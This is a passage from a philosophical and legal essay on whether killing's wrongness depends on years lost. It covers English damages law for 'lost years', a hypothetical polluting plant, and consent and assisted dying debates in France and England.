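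*Challenges to Human Equality* (McMahan 2008) states the general principle as the *equal wrongness thesis*, which holds that if the victim is a person and has done nothing to become liable to attack, the wrongness of killing does not depend on how much the victim loses. Killing an old person is as wrong as killing a young one, and killing a gloomy person is as wrong as killing a cheerful one. The thesis is hard to reconcile with the idea that killing is wrong because of the harm it does. McMahan's *Death, Killing, and War* argues that the badness of death for the victim cannot adequately explain why killing is wrong.

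The thesis is about how hard each killing would be to justify on its own, compared with others. It does not imply that someone who must choose between victims should be indifferent. McMahan describes a runaway train that will kill hundreds of people unless someone diverts it towards either a 20-year-old or a 90-year-old. Some liberals would divert it towards the 90-year-old, because she has less to lose. Many others think equality requires tossing a coin.

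McMahan's own position is not entirely clear. Karhu calls him a prominent defender of the thesis, but McMahan writes that in *The Ethics of Killing* he neither endorsed nor challenged it and only assumed it for the sake of argument.

### The case against equal wrongness

Karhu tries to refute the thesis by comparing killing with knocking someone unconscious. He argues as follows:

1. Killing a woman a month before she would have died is as wrong as knocking her unconscious for that last month.
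2. Knocking her unconscious for her last month is as wrong as knocking her unconscious for a month in the middle of her life.
3. By the equal wrongness thesis, killing someone with a month left is as wrong as killing someone with fifty good years left.
4. So killing someone with fifty good years left is as wrong as putting someone in a coma for a month, after which she wakes up and carries on.

Since the conclusion is absurd, Karhu gives up the thesis. The argument improves on an earlier one by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who pointed out that three claims cannot all be true: all killings of persons are equally wrong, longer periods of forced unconsciousness are worse than shorter ones, and taking conscious life by killing is exactly as wrong as taking the same amount by inducing a coma. Like Karhu, Lippert-Rasmussen rejected the first claim.

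A defender will probably resist step 1 or step 2. Against step 1, Matthew Hanser says a person in a coma continues in an impaired state, whereas a dead person does not continue at all. Frances Kamm thinks deciding on someone else's nonexistence against their will is part of what makes killing wrong. Karhu answers with an imaginary case in which a driver presses a button instead of running you over, and the button divides you like an amoeba into two people, who land safely on either side of the road. You have arguably ceased to exist, but the driver does not seem to have done anything like killing you, so ending someone's existence cannot be what makes killing specially wrong.

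Step 2 looks easier to deny, because a woman who loses a month of consciousness at 40 wakes up again, while a woman who loses her last month does not. But a difficulty remains even if step 2 is false. Suppose an attacker puts a man of 40 into a coma from which he wakes at 80, with one day to live. Killing him at 40 would surely have been at least as wrong. If all killings are equally wrong, then killing a person who has one day left is also at least as wrong as taking nearly forty years from this man. A convinced defender could accept that conclusion, but it is hard to believe.

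Soto (2013), in *Killing, wrongness, and equality*, goes further and argues that the permissibility of killing innocent people depends on their age. A possible compromise is that every killing has a fixed amount of wrongness, plus more for each year of life it takes. The table compares how the three views apply to the plant, assuming for illustration that the fixed part equals as much wrongness as taking 20 years of life. It counts only how much wrong each killing would involve.

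| View | Killing a resident with 5 years left | Killing a resident with 40 years left | Share of the total wrong done to the 4 younger victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lost only | 5 | 40 | 67% |
| Equal wrongness | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Fixed part of 20, plus years lost | 25 | 60 | 37.5% |

The compromise avoids the coma problem as long as the fixed part is worth less than about forty years. It also gives the nephew's victim nearly as strong a complaint as the 80-year-old resident has, which seems right. But neither the compromise nor Karhu's argument can support the idea that the older residents have no complaint. Karhu shows at most that some killings are worse than others.

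### A right to whatever time is left

The natural alternative is that the right protects whatever time a person would otherwise have had, somewhat like a right to the contents of one's wallet. Taking a wallet with £5 in it is theft, but the owner cannot complain to anybody that it did not contain £500.

On this reading, nobody may cut a life short, no matter how long it has already been or how little of it remains. Nobody infringed the right of the woman from the first section who died at 40 of an undetectable heart condition, because nobody took time from her. The reading leaves open whether anyone has to lengthen a life, how much worse it is to take forty years than five, and whether a person can give up the right by consenting.

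The words "would otherwise have had" cause trouble when something else was about to kill the victim. If a man's enemy shoots him a minute before a hired killer would have, and the right protects only the time he would otherwise have had, then the enemy took only one minute from him. McMahan calls the difficulty of deciding which other causes of death to ignore "the problem of the terminus". Likewise, if two plants each released enough soot to kill the same residents, each plant's owner could claim that it had made no difference. It seems better to treat the right as a right against being killed, and to use the lost time to help measure the harm afterwards.

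### What English law counts as killing

The best-known legal statement that the length of life lost does not matter comes from the trial of John Bodkin Adams, an Eastbourne doctor accused of murdering an elderly patient, Edith Alice Morrell, with opiates. According to Henry Palmer's report in the *Criminal Law Review* (1957), the judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that cutting her life short by weeks or months would be just as much murder as cutting it short by years, even if she was bound to die soon. The jury acquitted Adams.

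Devlin also made two remarks that seem to point the other way. Smith (2000), in *A Comment on Moor's Case*, quotes Devlin's advice that "no people of common sense" would say a doctor had caused a death that came at eleven o'clock instead of twelve, or on Monday instead of Tuesday. In a passage quoted in the New Zealand judgment *Seales v Attorney-General* (2015), Devlin said that a doctor who could no longer restore a patient's health could do what was proper and necessary to relieve pain, even if this shortened life "by hours or perhaps even longer".

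If the remark about Monday and Tuesday is about causation, shortening a life by a day is too little to count as killing. Smith rejects this interpretation. He says it is well established that any acceleration of death is a cause of it, and that the courts have instead given doctors a special defence. His view better explains the case of the nephew, since no court would excuse him for poisoning his aunt on the ground that she would have died a day later anyway. New Zealand's Crimes Act supports Smith on causation, because it treats hastening a person's death as killing them, even if they were already dying of a disease.

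English law also distinguishes killing from letting die. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a hospital to stop tube-feeding Tony Bland, who had suffered irreversible brain damage at 17 in the Hillsborough stadium disaster and never regained awareness. One doctor thought he might survive for up to five years on tube feeding, but he would die within about two weeks without it. According to The Independent's *Withdrawing patient's treatment is lawful*, Lord Keith held that the sanctity of life does not compel doctors to treat patients who refuse, but does forbid active measures to cut short a terminally ill patient's life.

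### Human rights law and the word "premature"

Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) states that "Everyone has the right to life, liberty and security of person." It mentions no length of life. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which binds the states that have joined it, calls the right to life inherent, requires the law to protect it, and adds that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The word "arbitrarily" limits the right somewhat as "unjustly" does in Thomson's account, and its meaning is nearly as open to dispute.

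The Human Rights Committee is the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its General Comment 36 (2018) describes the right to life in Article 6 as people's entitlement to be free from acts and omissions that are "intended or may be expected to cause their unnatural or premature death", and to enjoy a life with dignity. The comment is authoritative guidance, but it does not bind states as the Covenant does.

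"Premature" could mean "earlier than it would otherwise have come" or "before a certain age", as when health statisticians count deaths before 70 or 75. The choice matters for the plant. Someone of 80 who dies of heart disease after years of breathing soot does not obviously die an unnatural death, and if her death is not premature either, 16 of the 20 deaths fall outside the Committee's description.

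The comparative meaning fits the text much better. The Committee uses "premature" for deaths that acts are expected to *cause*, and it lists age among the grounds on which states may not discriminate in protecting life. The comparative meaning works less well for omissions, because almost any death comes earlier than it would have if the state had spent more on preventing it. Nearly every limit on a health budget would then allow premature deaths. A benchmark age would be one way to limit what states have to provide, but the Committee does not propose one. It relies instead on ideas such as reasonable measures and foreseeable threats, so a person who thinks that states owe everyone a normal lifespan needs an argument from outside the Covenant.

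### The plant's foreseen deaths

The operator would be killing the residents, not just letting them die, because it would release soot that they have to breathe. The relevant right is therefore the right not to be killed, which nearly everyone accepts. The operator's best defence is that it foresees the deaths without intending them. *How the Doctrine of Double Effect Rhetoric Harms Patients* lists the four conditions under which the doctrine of double effect permits such an act. The act must be permissible apart from its consequences, the agent must intend only the good result, the bad result must not be the means to the good one, and the good must reasonably outweigh the bad.

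The plant probably meets three of the conditions. Manufacturing is permissible in itself, and the operator would make the same money if the soot were harmless. The verdict then depends on whether £60 million a year outweighs 20 deaths, and the doctrine provides no method for comparing them.

The comparison with Adams is also weaker than it looks. Morrell's doctor could say that the drugs that might shorten her life were relieving her own pain. The plant's victims would die for an income that would mostly go to other people, and even if the government shared it equally, each resident would get only £60 a year. According to *Continuous deep sedation and homicide*, only doctors can appeal to the legal exception for foreseen deaths in palliative care.

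Other defendants face a stricter rule about foresight. Under *R v Woollin*, decided by the House of Lords in 1998, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was a virtually certain result of his act and he knew it. Heywood and Mullock, in *The value of life in English law*, think this makes it risky even for doctors to rely on double effect. With an average of 20 independent deaths a year, the chance that the plant would kill nobody in a given year is about 2 in a billion, so the operator cannot plausibly describe the deaths as accidents. Even so, prosecutors do not charge licensed polluters with murder, and they could rarely prove whose death the soot had caused.

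Another possible reply is that each resident faces only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being killed in any year. Whether imposing so small a risk infringes anyone's right is a separate question. Nozick did not treat pollution as a simple breach of a side constraint. He thought a ban on all pollution would forbid too much, and suggested allowing pollution where the people who benefit could pay enough to compensate those it harms.

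The government would also bear responsibility. In General Comment 36, the Committee holds that states must protect people from foreseeable threats to life from private parties, including pollution. In 2019 it found that Paraguay had violated Article 6 by failing to control pesticide spraying near the home of Rubén Portillo Cáceres, a farmer who died after exposure to it. A licence that permits 20 expected deaths a year is harder to defend than a failure to enforce the rules, because the officials who grant it know the figure.

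## Working out what is owed for years wrongfully taken

If the plant's operator wrongs the people it kills, it owes them something. It cannot give back their years, so the usual remedy is money. English judges have treated a shortened life as two losses, the life itself and the income the person would have received by living longer. Since 1982, a victim in England who lives long enough to claim has been able to recover the lost income, but not compensation for the lost life.

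### Paying for the life itself

For centuries, an injured person's claim under English law ended with their death, and in 1808 Lord Ellenborough held that nobody could sue in a civil court over a person's death. The American law professor Hubert Winston Smith (1950), in *Psychic Interest in Continuation of One's Own Life*, remarked that these rules made it cheaper to murder than to maim. From 1846 Parliament let dependants sue for lost support, and a 1934 Act let a dead person's estate pursue claims the person had acquired while alive.

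In *Flint v Lovell* (1935), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a living person could claim for a shortened life. Mrs Lovell's careless driving had badly injured an active man of 69. By the trial he was 70, and doctors expected him to die within a year, although he might otherwise have lived another eight or nine. The trial judge awarded him £4,000 on top of £400 in agreed losses. The Lovells' barrister argued that if a death was not an injury in civil law, a shortened life could not be one either, and that the court could count only the man's distress at knowing he would die soon. Two of the three appeal judges rejected this and allowed the trial judge to count the lost years themselves as part of the harm, while the third had doubts.

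The House of Lords approved that decision in *Rose v Ford* (1937). A woman of 23 was in a car crash, lost a leg and died four days later, unconscious for most of that time. The trial judge had awarded nothing for her shortened life because nobody had shown that she suffered from knowing about it. The Lords awarded her estate £1,000. Lord Atkin thought it enough that the driver had cut short the time in which she had "a normal expectation of enjoying life". He saw no need to decide whether people have something like a property right in their own lives, though he added, "I do not say that this is not so."

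After *Rose*, judges had to set a sum for the lost life in every such case, and their awards varied widely. The House of Lords addressed the problem in *Benham v Gambling* (1940), which concerned a boy of two and a half who died on the day of a car crash without regaining consciousness. The Lords cut his estate's award from £1,200 to £200. Viscount Simon, the Lord Chancellor, said that judges should value the prospect of a predominantly happy life rather than the prospect of a long one. Wealth and social position made no difference to the sum, as New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age (1941) reported. The Spectator's *The Value of a Life Not Lived* compared the judges' argument to the old dispute over how many angels can dance on the point of a pin.

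Lord Simon's reasoning has some gaps. He thought a small child should get less because nobody could tell how happy the child would have been, but uncertainty alone does not lower an estimate. If a child's life was equally likely to contain 20 or 60 units of happiness, the average is 40, the same as for an adult whose life would certainly have contained 40. Length also still matters on a measure based on happiness, because even on the neutral container theory, sixty happy years are usually worth more than six.

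Lord Simon's better argument was that money and happiness are "incommensurables", meaning that they can't be compared on a common scale. If no sum is the right one, a modest standard sum at least treats people alike. He concluded that judges should choose "very moderate figures" for children and adults.

The figure soon became conventional, with judges awarding roughly the same amount to everyone. *Naylor v Yorkshire Electricity Board* (1967) concerned a man of 20 who died of an electric shock at work. The trial judge heard that the pound had been worth two and a half times as much in 1941, so he raised the figure from £200 to £500. One judge in the Court of Appeal called £500 ridiculous, and the court doubled it. The House of Lords restored the £500.

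Parliament abolished the award in the Administration of Justice Act 1982. Judges must still take account of an injured person's suffering from knowing they will die sooner, which is close to what the Lovells' barrister had argued for in 1934. The Act also created a fixed payment, originally £3,500, for the survivors' bereavement rather than for the years the dead person lost. It went to the dead person's husband or wife, or to one or both parents if the dead person was an unmarried child.

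Smith found that by 1950 most American courts that had considered the question had made a similar division, compensating people for the income they would have earned in the years they lost but not for the loss of life itself. In *Richmond Gas Co. v. Baker* (1897), an Indiana court overturned a $4,500 verdict for an 85-year-old woman severely injured in a gas explosion, because the trial judge had let the jury consider whether she would die sooner. The court held that money could not measure the value of human life. Smith thought it had misapplied Lord Ellenborough's rule, which concerned a husband suing over his wife's death, because the Indiana woman was alive and suing over her own injury.

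### Paying for the income

English lawyers use "lost years" to mean the years a person would have lived but is now expected to lose. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *The Supreme Court Allows Lost Years Claims for Children in CCC* (2026) gives the example of someone who would have worked until 68 but will now probably die at 55, losing thirteen years' earnings and a pension.

In 1961 the Court of Appeal refused to compensate injured people for the earnings they would lose by dying early. The House of Lords overruled that decision in 1978, in *Pickett v British Rail Engineering*. Mr Pickett had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, from asbestos at work, and at 53 he had a year to live. The Lords allowed his claim for the earnings he would have had in his lost years, minus his probable living expenses. Their main concern was his family, because they assumed that once he had won his own case his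 widow could not bring another after his death. But most of the judges also said that a man with no dependants could make the same claim. Lord Wilberforce pointed out that such a man might be working for other people or causes.

The judges explained Mr Pickett's loss in two ways. Lord Wilberforce treated his ability to earn as an asset that lost value when he fell ill, so that he suffered the loss while he was alive. Lord Salmon and Lord Scarman seem to have thought of the loss as a stream of future wages, most of which would have arrived after his death. The Supreme Court of Canada took the first approach in 1978, as the High Court of Australia had in 1966.

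*Gammell v Wilson*, reported in 1982, extended the rule to the estates of two young men, aged 15 and 22, who had died in accidents. Lord Diplock explained that the deduction covered what the victim would have spent on "living expenses and pleasures", because death saved that expense. Lord Fraser thought that estimating such young men's earnings was "little more than speculation". The decision also meant that a defendant might have to compensate both the estate and the dependants for much the same lost income. The 1982 Act therefore barred estates from claiming income for the time after death. People who are still alive when their case is decided can claim income for the years they are expected to lose.

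Children remained a difficulty. In *Croke v Wiseman*, also reported in 1982, a boy had suffered a brain injury at 21 months and would probably die at 40. The Court of Appeal awarded him lost earnings up to 40, based on the national average wage, but nothing for the years after that. Lord Justice Griffiths reasoned that awards for lost years were meant to support dependants, and this boy would never have any.

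### The child whose life expectancy fell to 29

The UK Supreme Court overruled *Croke* by four to one in *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026). The hospital had admitted that its negligence deprived a baby girl of oxygen at her birth in 2015. She has cerebral palsy and depends on others for all her care, and her life expectancy is 29. Both sides agreed that without the injury she would probably have worked until 68 and then drawn a pension. They also agreed on £160,000 for her lost earnings up to the age of 29. Her lawyers wanted another £823,506 for the lost years. The trial judge thought the true figure would be much lower, but *Croke* prevented him from awarding anything for those years.

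Lord Reed, who gave the main judgment, held that the girl's claim was for her own loss, so it did not matter whether anyone would ever depend on her. Courts do not ask injured people how they will use their damages. He also rejected the hospital's argument that a small child's future earnings are too speculative to estimate. Every claim for future earnings involves guesswork, and a defendant who destroys the evidence of what a child would have become should not benefit from its absence. Judges can now use actuarial tables and detailed earnings statistics.

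The majority also found it odd to accept estimates of the girl's earnings up to her expected death and reject them from the next day. Lord Stephens imagined a car crash that leaves identical twins unable ever to work. One will live to 30 and the other to 40. If *Croke* were right, the twin who lives longer would receive damages for lost earnings in her thirties and her sister would not, although the evidence about what each would have earned is the same.

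Lady Rose, dissenting, objected that damages should reflect what a particular person lost. An adult has a work record, but a court estimating a baby's earnings has to rely on her sex, her family and their social class. Lady Rose noted that the 15-year-old in *Gammell*, whose father was Romany, had earned money from fruit picking and road surfacing. She asked whether a court would have assumed the same career for him if he had been killed at birth. She accepted that her objection applied equally to the £160,000, but thought an exception was justified there because the girl will need money while she is alive but not afterwards. She also mentioned the cost to the National Health Service, since the hospital already owed the girl a lump sum of £6,866,615.

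Her worry about social class seems sound, but it is more a reason to change how judges estimate earnings than a reason to award nothing. A court could assume average earnings for every injured baby, as the judges in *Croke* did for that boy. Poorer families would then receive more, but the award would be a less accurate estimate of what the particular child lost.

Lord Burrows agreed with the result but doubted the rule in *Pickett* that it depends on. He reasoned that a dead person cannot lose wages, and quoted a textbook's remark about "wages in heaven". Treating a person's earning capacity as an asset avoids this objection, but he was uneasy about thinking of human beings that way. Limiting the awards to people with dependants would also avoid it, but claimants would then receive money for somebody else's loss. Nobody had asked the court to reconsider *Pickett*, and he hoped that seven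 judges would do so in a later case.

Lord Burrows's puzzle is less serious on the deprivation account, because a loss can count even if nobody is around to feel it. But the account doesn't fit these awards well. The girl will mainly lose the experiences and relationships she would have had after 29. The law gives her nothing for those, but compensates her for the income she would have had left after supporting herself.

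### A worked award

Suppose a 40-year-old resident learns that soot from the plant has given her a fatal disease and that she has 2 years to live. Without the disease, she would have worked until 68 and died at 80. She takes home £30,000 a year and would have had a pension of £12,000 a year. Assume that she would have spent half of each on living expenses.

Courts multiply the yearly loss by a *multiplier*, which is the number of years lost, reduced because the claimant gets the money early and can invest it. With an assumed return of 1% a year, the multiplier for her working years is

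(1.01⁻² − 1.01⁻²⁸) / 0.01 = 22.35,

because those years begin 2 years from now and end 28 years from now. The same method gives 8.52 for her retirement. Real multipliers also allow for the chance that she would have lost her job or died early anyway.

| Lost period | Years | Yearly income | After living expenses | Multiplier | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, age 42 to 68 | 26 | £30,000 | £15,000 | 22.35 | £335,000 |
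| Retirement, age 68 to 80 | 12 | £12,000 | £6,000 | 8.52 | £51,000 |
| Total | 38 | | | | £386,000 |

The award depends heavily on the deduction for living expenses. If it were 75%, as a court assumed for a boy of 16 in 1992, she would get £193,000. Lord Burrows expects high deductions for young children, and 39 Essex Chambers' *Supreme Court Holds That Damages for Lost Years Can Be Awarded* (2026) predicts further litigation over how to calculate their awards.

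The award also depends far more on income than on time. A 40-year-old neighbour with the same disease and expected pension, but no earnings, would get £51,000 for the same 38 lost years. An 80-year-old resident on that pension, who would die in 1 year instead of 5, would get about £23,000. If the soot killed a single woman with no dependants overnight, her estate could claim nothing for the lost years, so Smith's remark about murder and maiming is still partly true.

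At these rates, the plant's 4 younger and 16 older victims would together receive about £1.9 million a year, even if they all lived long enough to sue and could prove what had made them ill. The operator could easily pay that out of its £60 million. A government that used such awards to price the licence would leave out most of what the residents lose, because English law assigns no monetary value to the life itself.

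### Correcting a wrong and sharing out years

Aristotle distinguished corrective justice, which puts right a wrong one person did to another, from distributive justice, which shares out goods among the members of a community. Damages belong to corrective justice. Their purpose, according to the standard statement that Lord Reed quoted from an 1880 case, is to put injured people, as nearly as money can, in the position they would have been in without the wrong.

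The baseline is therefore the life this particular person would have had. Normal life expectancy is evidence of this, because for most people it is the best available prediction. Suppose a careless driver had injured the woman with the undetectable heart condition, so that she died at 39 instead of 40. He would owe damages for one lost year. If everyone were owed 80 years and the courts enforced that debt against wrongdoers, he would have to pay for 41, although he caused the loss of only one. The man in *Flint* had already reached 70, the span that Williams said people commonly feel entitled to, and the court still let him claim for the years he would have had after that.

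*CCC* is consistent with this. A newborn has no history, and the parties assumed that the child would have had a normal lifespan because nothing suggested otherwise. If tests had shown an inherited disease that would have killed her at 35, the lost years would have run from 29 to 35.

Lord Atkin's unanswered question about property makes no difference here, because even if people owned their future years, they could complain only if someone took them, as with the contents of a wallet. Anyone who thinks the woman with the heart condition was owed a normal lifespan needs an argument from distributive justice about what other people should do for those who die early from natural causes.

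In practice, both kinds of justice may have to be funded from the same money. The Sheffield hospital is part of a public health service, so money it pays to one injured child can't be spent on treating other patients, some of whom will also die young. Lady Rose counted that cost against the claim. Lord Reed held that any limit on such awards for reasons of social policy should come from Parliament.

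## When people give up their own years

Damages compensate people for being wronged, but a person who freely accepts a loss may not have been wronged. If people can release others from the duty not to shorten their lives, as a patient releases her surgeon from the duty not to cut her, then some lifespan trades wrong nobody, however many years people give up.

### Giving up a life and keeping the right

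Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, argued that people may be free to agree to die even if their right to life is "unalienable", as the American Declaration of Independence says. If people may never give up their lives, the right is *mandatory* and amounts to a duty to go on living. But if they may never give up the right itself, it can still be *discretionary*, which leaves them free to use it or not.

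Children's right to education is mandatory, since they have to go to school, but the right to own property is discretionary. A man who gives away all his money and lives by begging still has the right to earn and keep more. Feinberg thought the right to life could be discretionary too. A patient who asks a friend to help her die *waives* her right, releasing that friend from the duty not to kill her. She would *relinquish* the right only if she irrevocably agreed that someone could kill her whenever he liked.

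Feinberg admitted that the comparison with property is imperfect, because a dead person cannot get her life back the way the beggar can start earning again. But someone who chooses to give up her life can change her mind until she dies.

Defenders of a mandatory right to life have to say that continuing to live is always good for a person, whatever she thinks. This is close to the "fantastic" version of the valuable container theory, on which no amount of suffering could make a life not worth living. Few people believe that. At the other extreme, some people think a free adult may give up any right if the choice is informed, well considered and uncoerced. Feinberg noted that the state might still refuse to recognise a contract to give up a right, because it may never have good enough evidence that the person signed freely.

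Feinberg also accepted limits on waiving the right to life. Someone with young children, for example, may owe it to them to stay alive. He imagined a spring festival at which armed male volunteers hunt one another in a forest for an hour. He thought the state could ban it without denying anyone's discretionary right, partly because the deaths would leave widows and orphans, and partly because young men who feared disgrace might not really be volunteers. In a later book, which Richard Arneson quotes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg wrote that a reckless person's life "belongs to him and to no one else".

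### Raz on choosing the time and manner of death

Many supporters of voluntary euthanasia want a narrow right, for people who face great pain, total dependence or a vegetative state. Raz thought no such narrow right makes sense. In a summary of his lecture "Death in Our Life", which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2012) reproduced, he argued that people have the right because being able to decide when and how they die is valuable to them. This ability is what Hohfeld called a power, because using it changes other people's duties. If having the power is valuable in itself, it is valuable to people who are not in pain, and even to people who never use it.

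Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill*, describes how his wife Anne, who had cancer, made preparations to take her own life if she needed to. He writes that her quality of life "soared" once the plans were in place. She eventually died naturally, having benefited from the option without giving up any time.

Having more options can also harm people. In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher David Velleman holds that a right to die would harm many patients even if none of them ever chose death by mistake. While a sick man has no such option, nobody can ask him why he is still alive. Once he has it, his survival becomes his own decision, and he may feel that he has to justify it to the relatives who look after him. Similarly, a cashier who cannot open the safe has less to fear from robbers than one who can. Velleman quotes an earlier warning by the law professor Yale Kamisar about patients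 who do not want to die but "feel they should not live on".

Velleman's objection is more serious for Raz than for supporters of a narrow right, because a wider right would make survival optional for more people. Raz's defenders can reply that patients may already refuse ventilators and chemotherapy, which exposes them to some of the same pressure, and hardly anyone wants to abolish that freedom. Velleman's argument does not show how many people would feel pushed into dying, which is an empirical question.

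Edward (2022), in *Euthanasia and well-being*, objects that Raz's remarks in the lecture about lives of unremitting great pain are inconsistent with the account of well-being in Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom*. Even if Edward is right, Raz could revise his view of which lives are worth living and keep most of his case for the power, because that case does not depend on the person's life being bad.

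### The reply from the sanctity of life

Keown's principle rules out intentional killing even with consent, because a willing victim is still innocent. But it leaves people free to make many choices that shorten their own lives. A patient may refuse chemotherapy that is too burdensome, and a miner may take a dangerous job, since neither is trying to die. Keown and Feinberg would therefore agree about most of the ways people give up years, but they disagree about cases where death is the aim.

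Kamm argued in the Boston Review that a doctor's aim should not matter so much. Most people accept that a doctor may give a consenting patient enough morphine to relieve her pain, even if the doctor foresees that it will kill her, provided death is a lesser evil for her than the pain. Doctors may also cause lesser evils on purpose when nothing else will produce a greater medical good. If death can be the lesser evil, Kamm saw no good reason to let a doctor cause it as a foreseen side effect but never intentionally.

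One possible answer is that death differs from other evils because it destroys the person whom the relief was supposed to help. Velleman develops this thought in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, which begins with his anger, as a cancer patient, at a smoker who laughed about getting cancer in the future. He argues that what is good for a person matters only because the person matters. Ending a person's existence to benefit him or spare him harm therefore treats his good as more important than he is.

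Velleman's argument is hard to apply to ordinary lifespan trades. A smoker who dies at 70 instead of 80 has exchanged one finite life for a shorter one. If he shows too little respect for himself, perhaps so does a mountaineer, or a grandmother who refuses a diet that would give her an extra year.

Dworkin drew the opposite conclusion from the sanctity of life. He thought some people see a long decline into dementia or unconsciousness as spoiling the life they have made. For them, staying alive as long as possible would waste their investment in that life, so respect for the sacredness of life could be a reason to let them die.

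### How much time people say they would trade

Health economists measure people's willingness to give up years with the *time trade-off*. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for 10 years in poor health and then dying. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health, perhaps 5 years, and asks which the person would prefer. If the person chooses the 10 years, the interviewer raises the offer, and if the person chooses the shorter life, the interviewer lowers it. This continues until the person finds the two lives equally good. The score for the health state is

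score = years in full health ÷ years in poor health.

If someone would trade 10 years in poor health for 9 years in full health, but not for fewer than 9, that state of poor health gets a score of 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. Planners can use such scores to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

The score may reflect the value of being alive as well as the person's health. Suppose the contents of a year are worth 0.5 in poor health and 1 in full health. On the neutral container theory, 10 years in poor health are worth 5, the same as 5 years in full health, so the score is 0.5. If each year of being alive adds a bonus of 0.3, the 10 years are worth 8 and each healthy year is worth 1.3. The person would then want about 6.2 healthy years in exchange for the 10, and the score would rise to 0.62 although the illness is no milder.

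In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked 414 patients at four American academic medical centres how much time in excellent health would be as good as one year in their current health. The average answer was 9.7 months, or 0.81 of a year. Only 31% of the patients rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet 69% would give up at most one month of the twelve. Another 6% would have accepted two weeks or less in excellent health instead of the year.

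The researchers also interviewed the patients' surrogates, the relatives and others who would make decisions for them. On average, surrogates expected patients to trade more time than they would, by 0.05, or about 18 days in a year. But one surrogate in five underestimated the patient's score by at least 0.25, or three months in a year. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to trade slightly less time, by 0.04.

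The study included only patients who could be interviewed and understood the question, so its results may not apply to the sickest or most confused. But the patients' answers were consistent with their other wishes, since those who would give up less time were more likely to want resuscitation. The amount of time they would give up was only weakly related to how they rated their quality of life, and the researchers concluded that doctors should ask very old patients directly.

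An earlier study by Tsevat's group, *Health values of the seriously ill*, covered 1,438 patients, about half of whom the researchers expected to die within six months. The average score was 0.73, equivalent to giving up a little over three months of a year. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* that the group had also questioned people with HIV or AIDS, and that many refused to trade any time, even as the disease progressed. The geriatrician Christine Cassel told the newspaper that people adapt to illness.

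People may answer differently when they only imagine being ill. In a later Australian study of women aged 75 and over, about four in five said they would rather be dead than suffer a bad hip fracture and move to a nursing home. American researchers asked people to imagine 80 healthy years followed by a fatal month in intensive care. Three-quarters would give up some healthy life for better care in that last month, and the median for the whole group was about eight months. The patients in Tsevat's studies suggest that some of these people would change their minds if they actually became that ill.

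### Assisted dying in France and England

France and England reached opposite decisions on assisted dying in 2026. The French National Assembly passed its law on 15 July by 291 votes to 241, after the Senate had rejected it three times. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that patients must be adults with a serious and incurable condition in an advanced phase, whose suffering resists treatment or is unbearable to them, and must be able to express a free and informed wish. A doctor decides after consulting colleagues from several professions, and the patient must then wait at least two days before confirming the request.

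The French government had said on info.gouv.fr that it would ask the Constitutional Council whether the short waiting period and the rules for adults under legal protection respected personal liberty and human dignity. On 14 August the Council upheld the law, with three reservations about how to interpret it. According to AP-HP's *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026), a summary from the Paris public hospitals, the Council found no breach of human dignity and thought the procedure could establish that a patient's wish was free and informed. The law is dated 18 August, but 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026) reported that it would not apply until the government had issued several decrees, probably in early 2027. President Macron welcomed the law in the name of dignity, apparently meaning that patients should not have to endure such suffering, while critics argued that the state must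 protect dignity even when a patient asks to die.

The House of Commons rejected an assisted dying bill for England and Wales by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September, according to Scripps News' *UK lawmakers reject assisted dying bill after emotional debate* (2026). An almost identical bill had passed the Commons in 2025 but ran out of time in the House of Lords. The 2026 bill covered mentally competent adults whom doctors expected to die within six months. Two doctors and a review panel would have had to check that each patient had a settled and informed wish to die and was under no pressure, and most patients would then have waited another 14 days.

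Humanists UK's *Assisted dying* (2021) presents the supporters' case as one of individual choice and dignity, which is close to Feinberg's view. Some opponents relied on the sanctity of life, but others did not. Gill, a Labour MP, argued in *MPs would be right to vote against the assisted dying bill* (2026) that the answer should be "not now" because of a crisis in care. Her concern is whether patients who choose to die have a decent alternative.

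### When consent settles the matter

Feinberg's three requirements, that a choice be informed, well considered and uncoerced, are a good start. A person has to know roughly how likely the loss is and how much time is at stake, she needs enough time to think, and nobody may threaten her or wear her down. Gill's argument suggests a further requirement, that refusing leave her with something acceptable. A man who asks to die because no hospice has a bed has made an informed choice, but he still has a complaint against somebody about the shortage. Finally, a waiver covers only the claims of the person who gives it, so a father can accept a risk to himself without accepting it for his daughter.

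The French law and the English bill both require more than these conditions, so a healthy man of 40 might meet them all and still get no help from a doctor. Raz would find the restriction hard to defend, since the power to choose is valuable to the healthy man too. But the restriction limits how much life a mistake can take away. If a panel wrongly decides that a patient with six months left has a settled wish to die, she loses about six months, while the healthy man could lose 40 years to the same mistake.

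### Why living near the plant is not consent

Residents do not release the plant's operator from a duty merely by staying in their homes, because a waiver is something a person does. The operator might reply that those who dislike the soot can move away, but many residents arrived before the plant, some are children, and some could not afford to leave. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, whose only way of refusing the captain's authority is to jump into the sea.

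Residents may also misunderstand the risk they are accepting. The average of 1 in 50,000 a year is misleading because 16 of the 20 victims are aged 80. If 8,000 residents are that age, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 500. An 80-year-old who agreed on the basis of the average would not have agreed to the real risk. Officials could not safely guess on older residents' behalf either, because surrogates in Tsevat's study often underestimated how much patients valued their remaining time.

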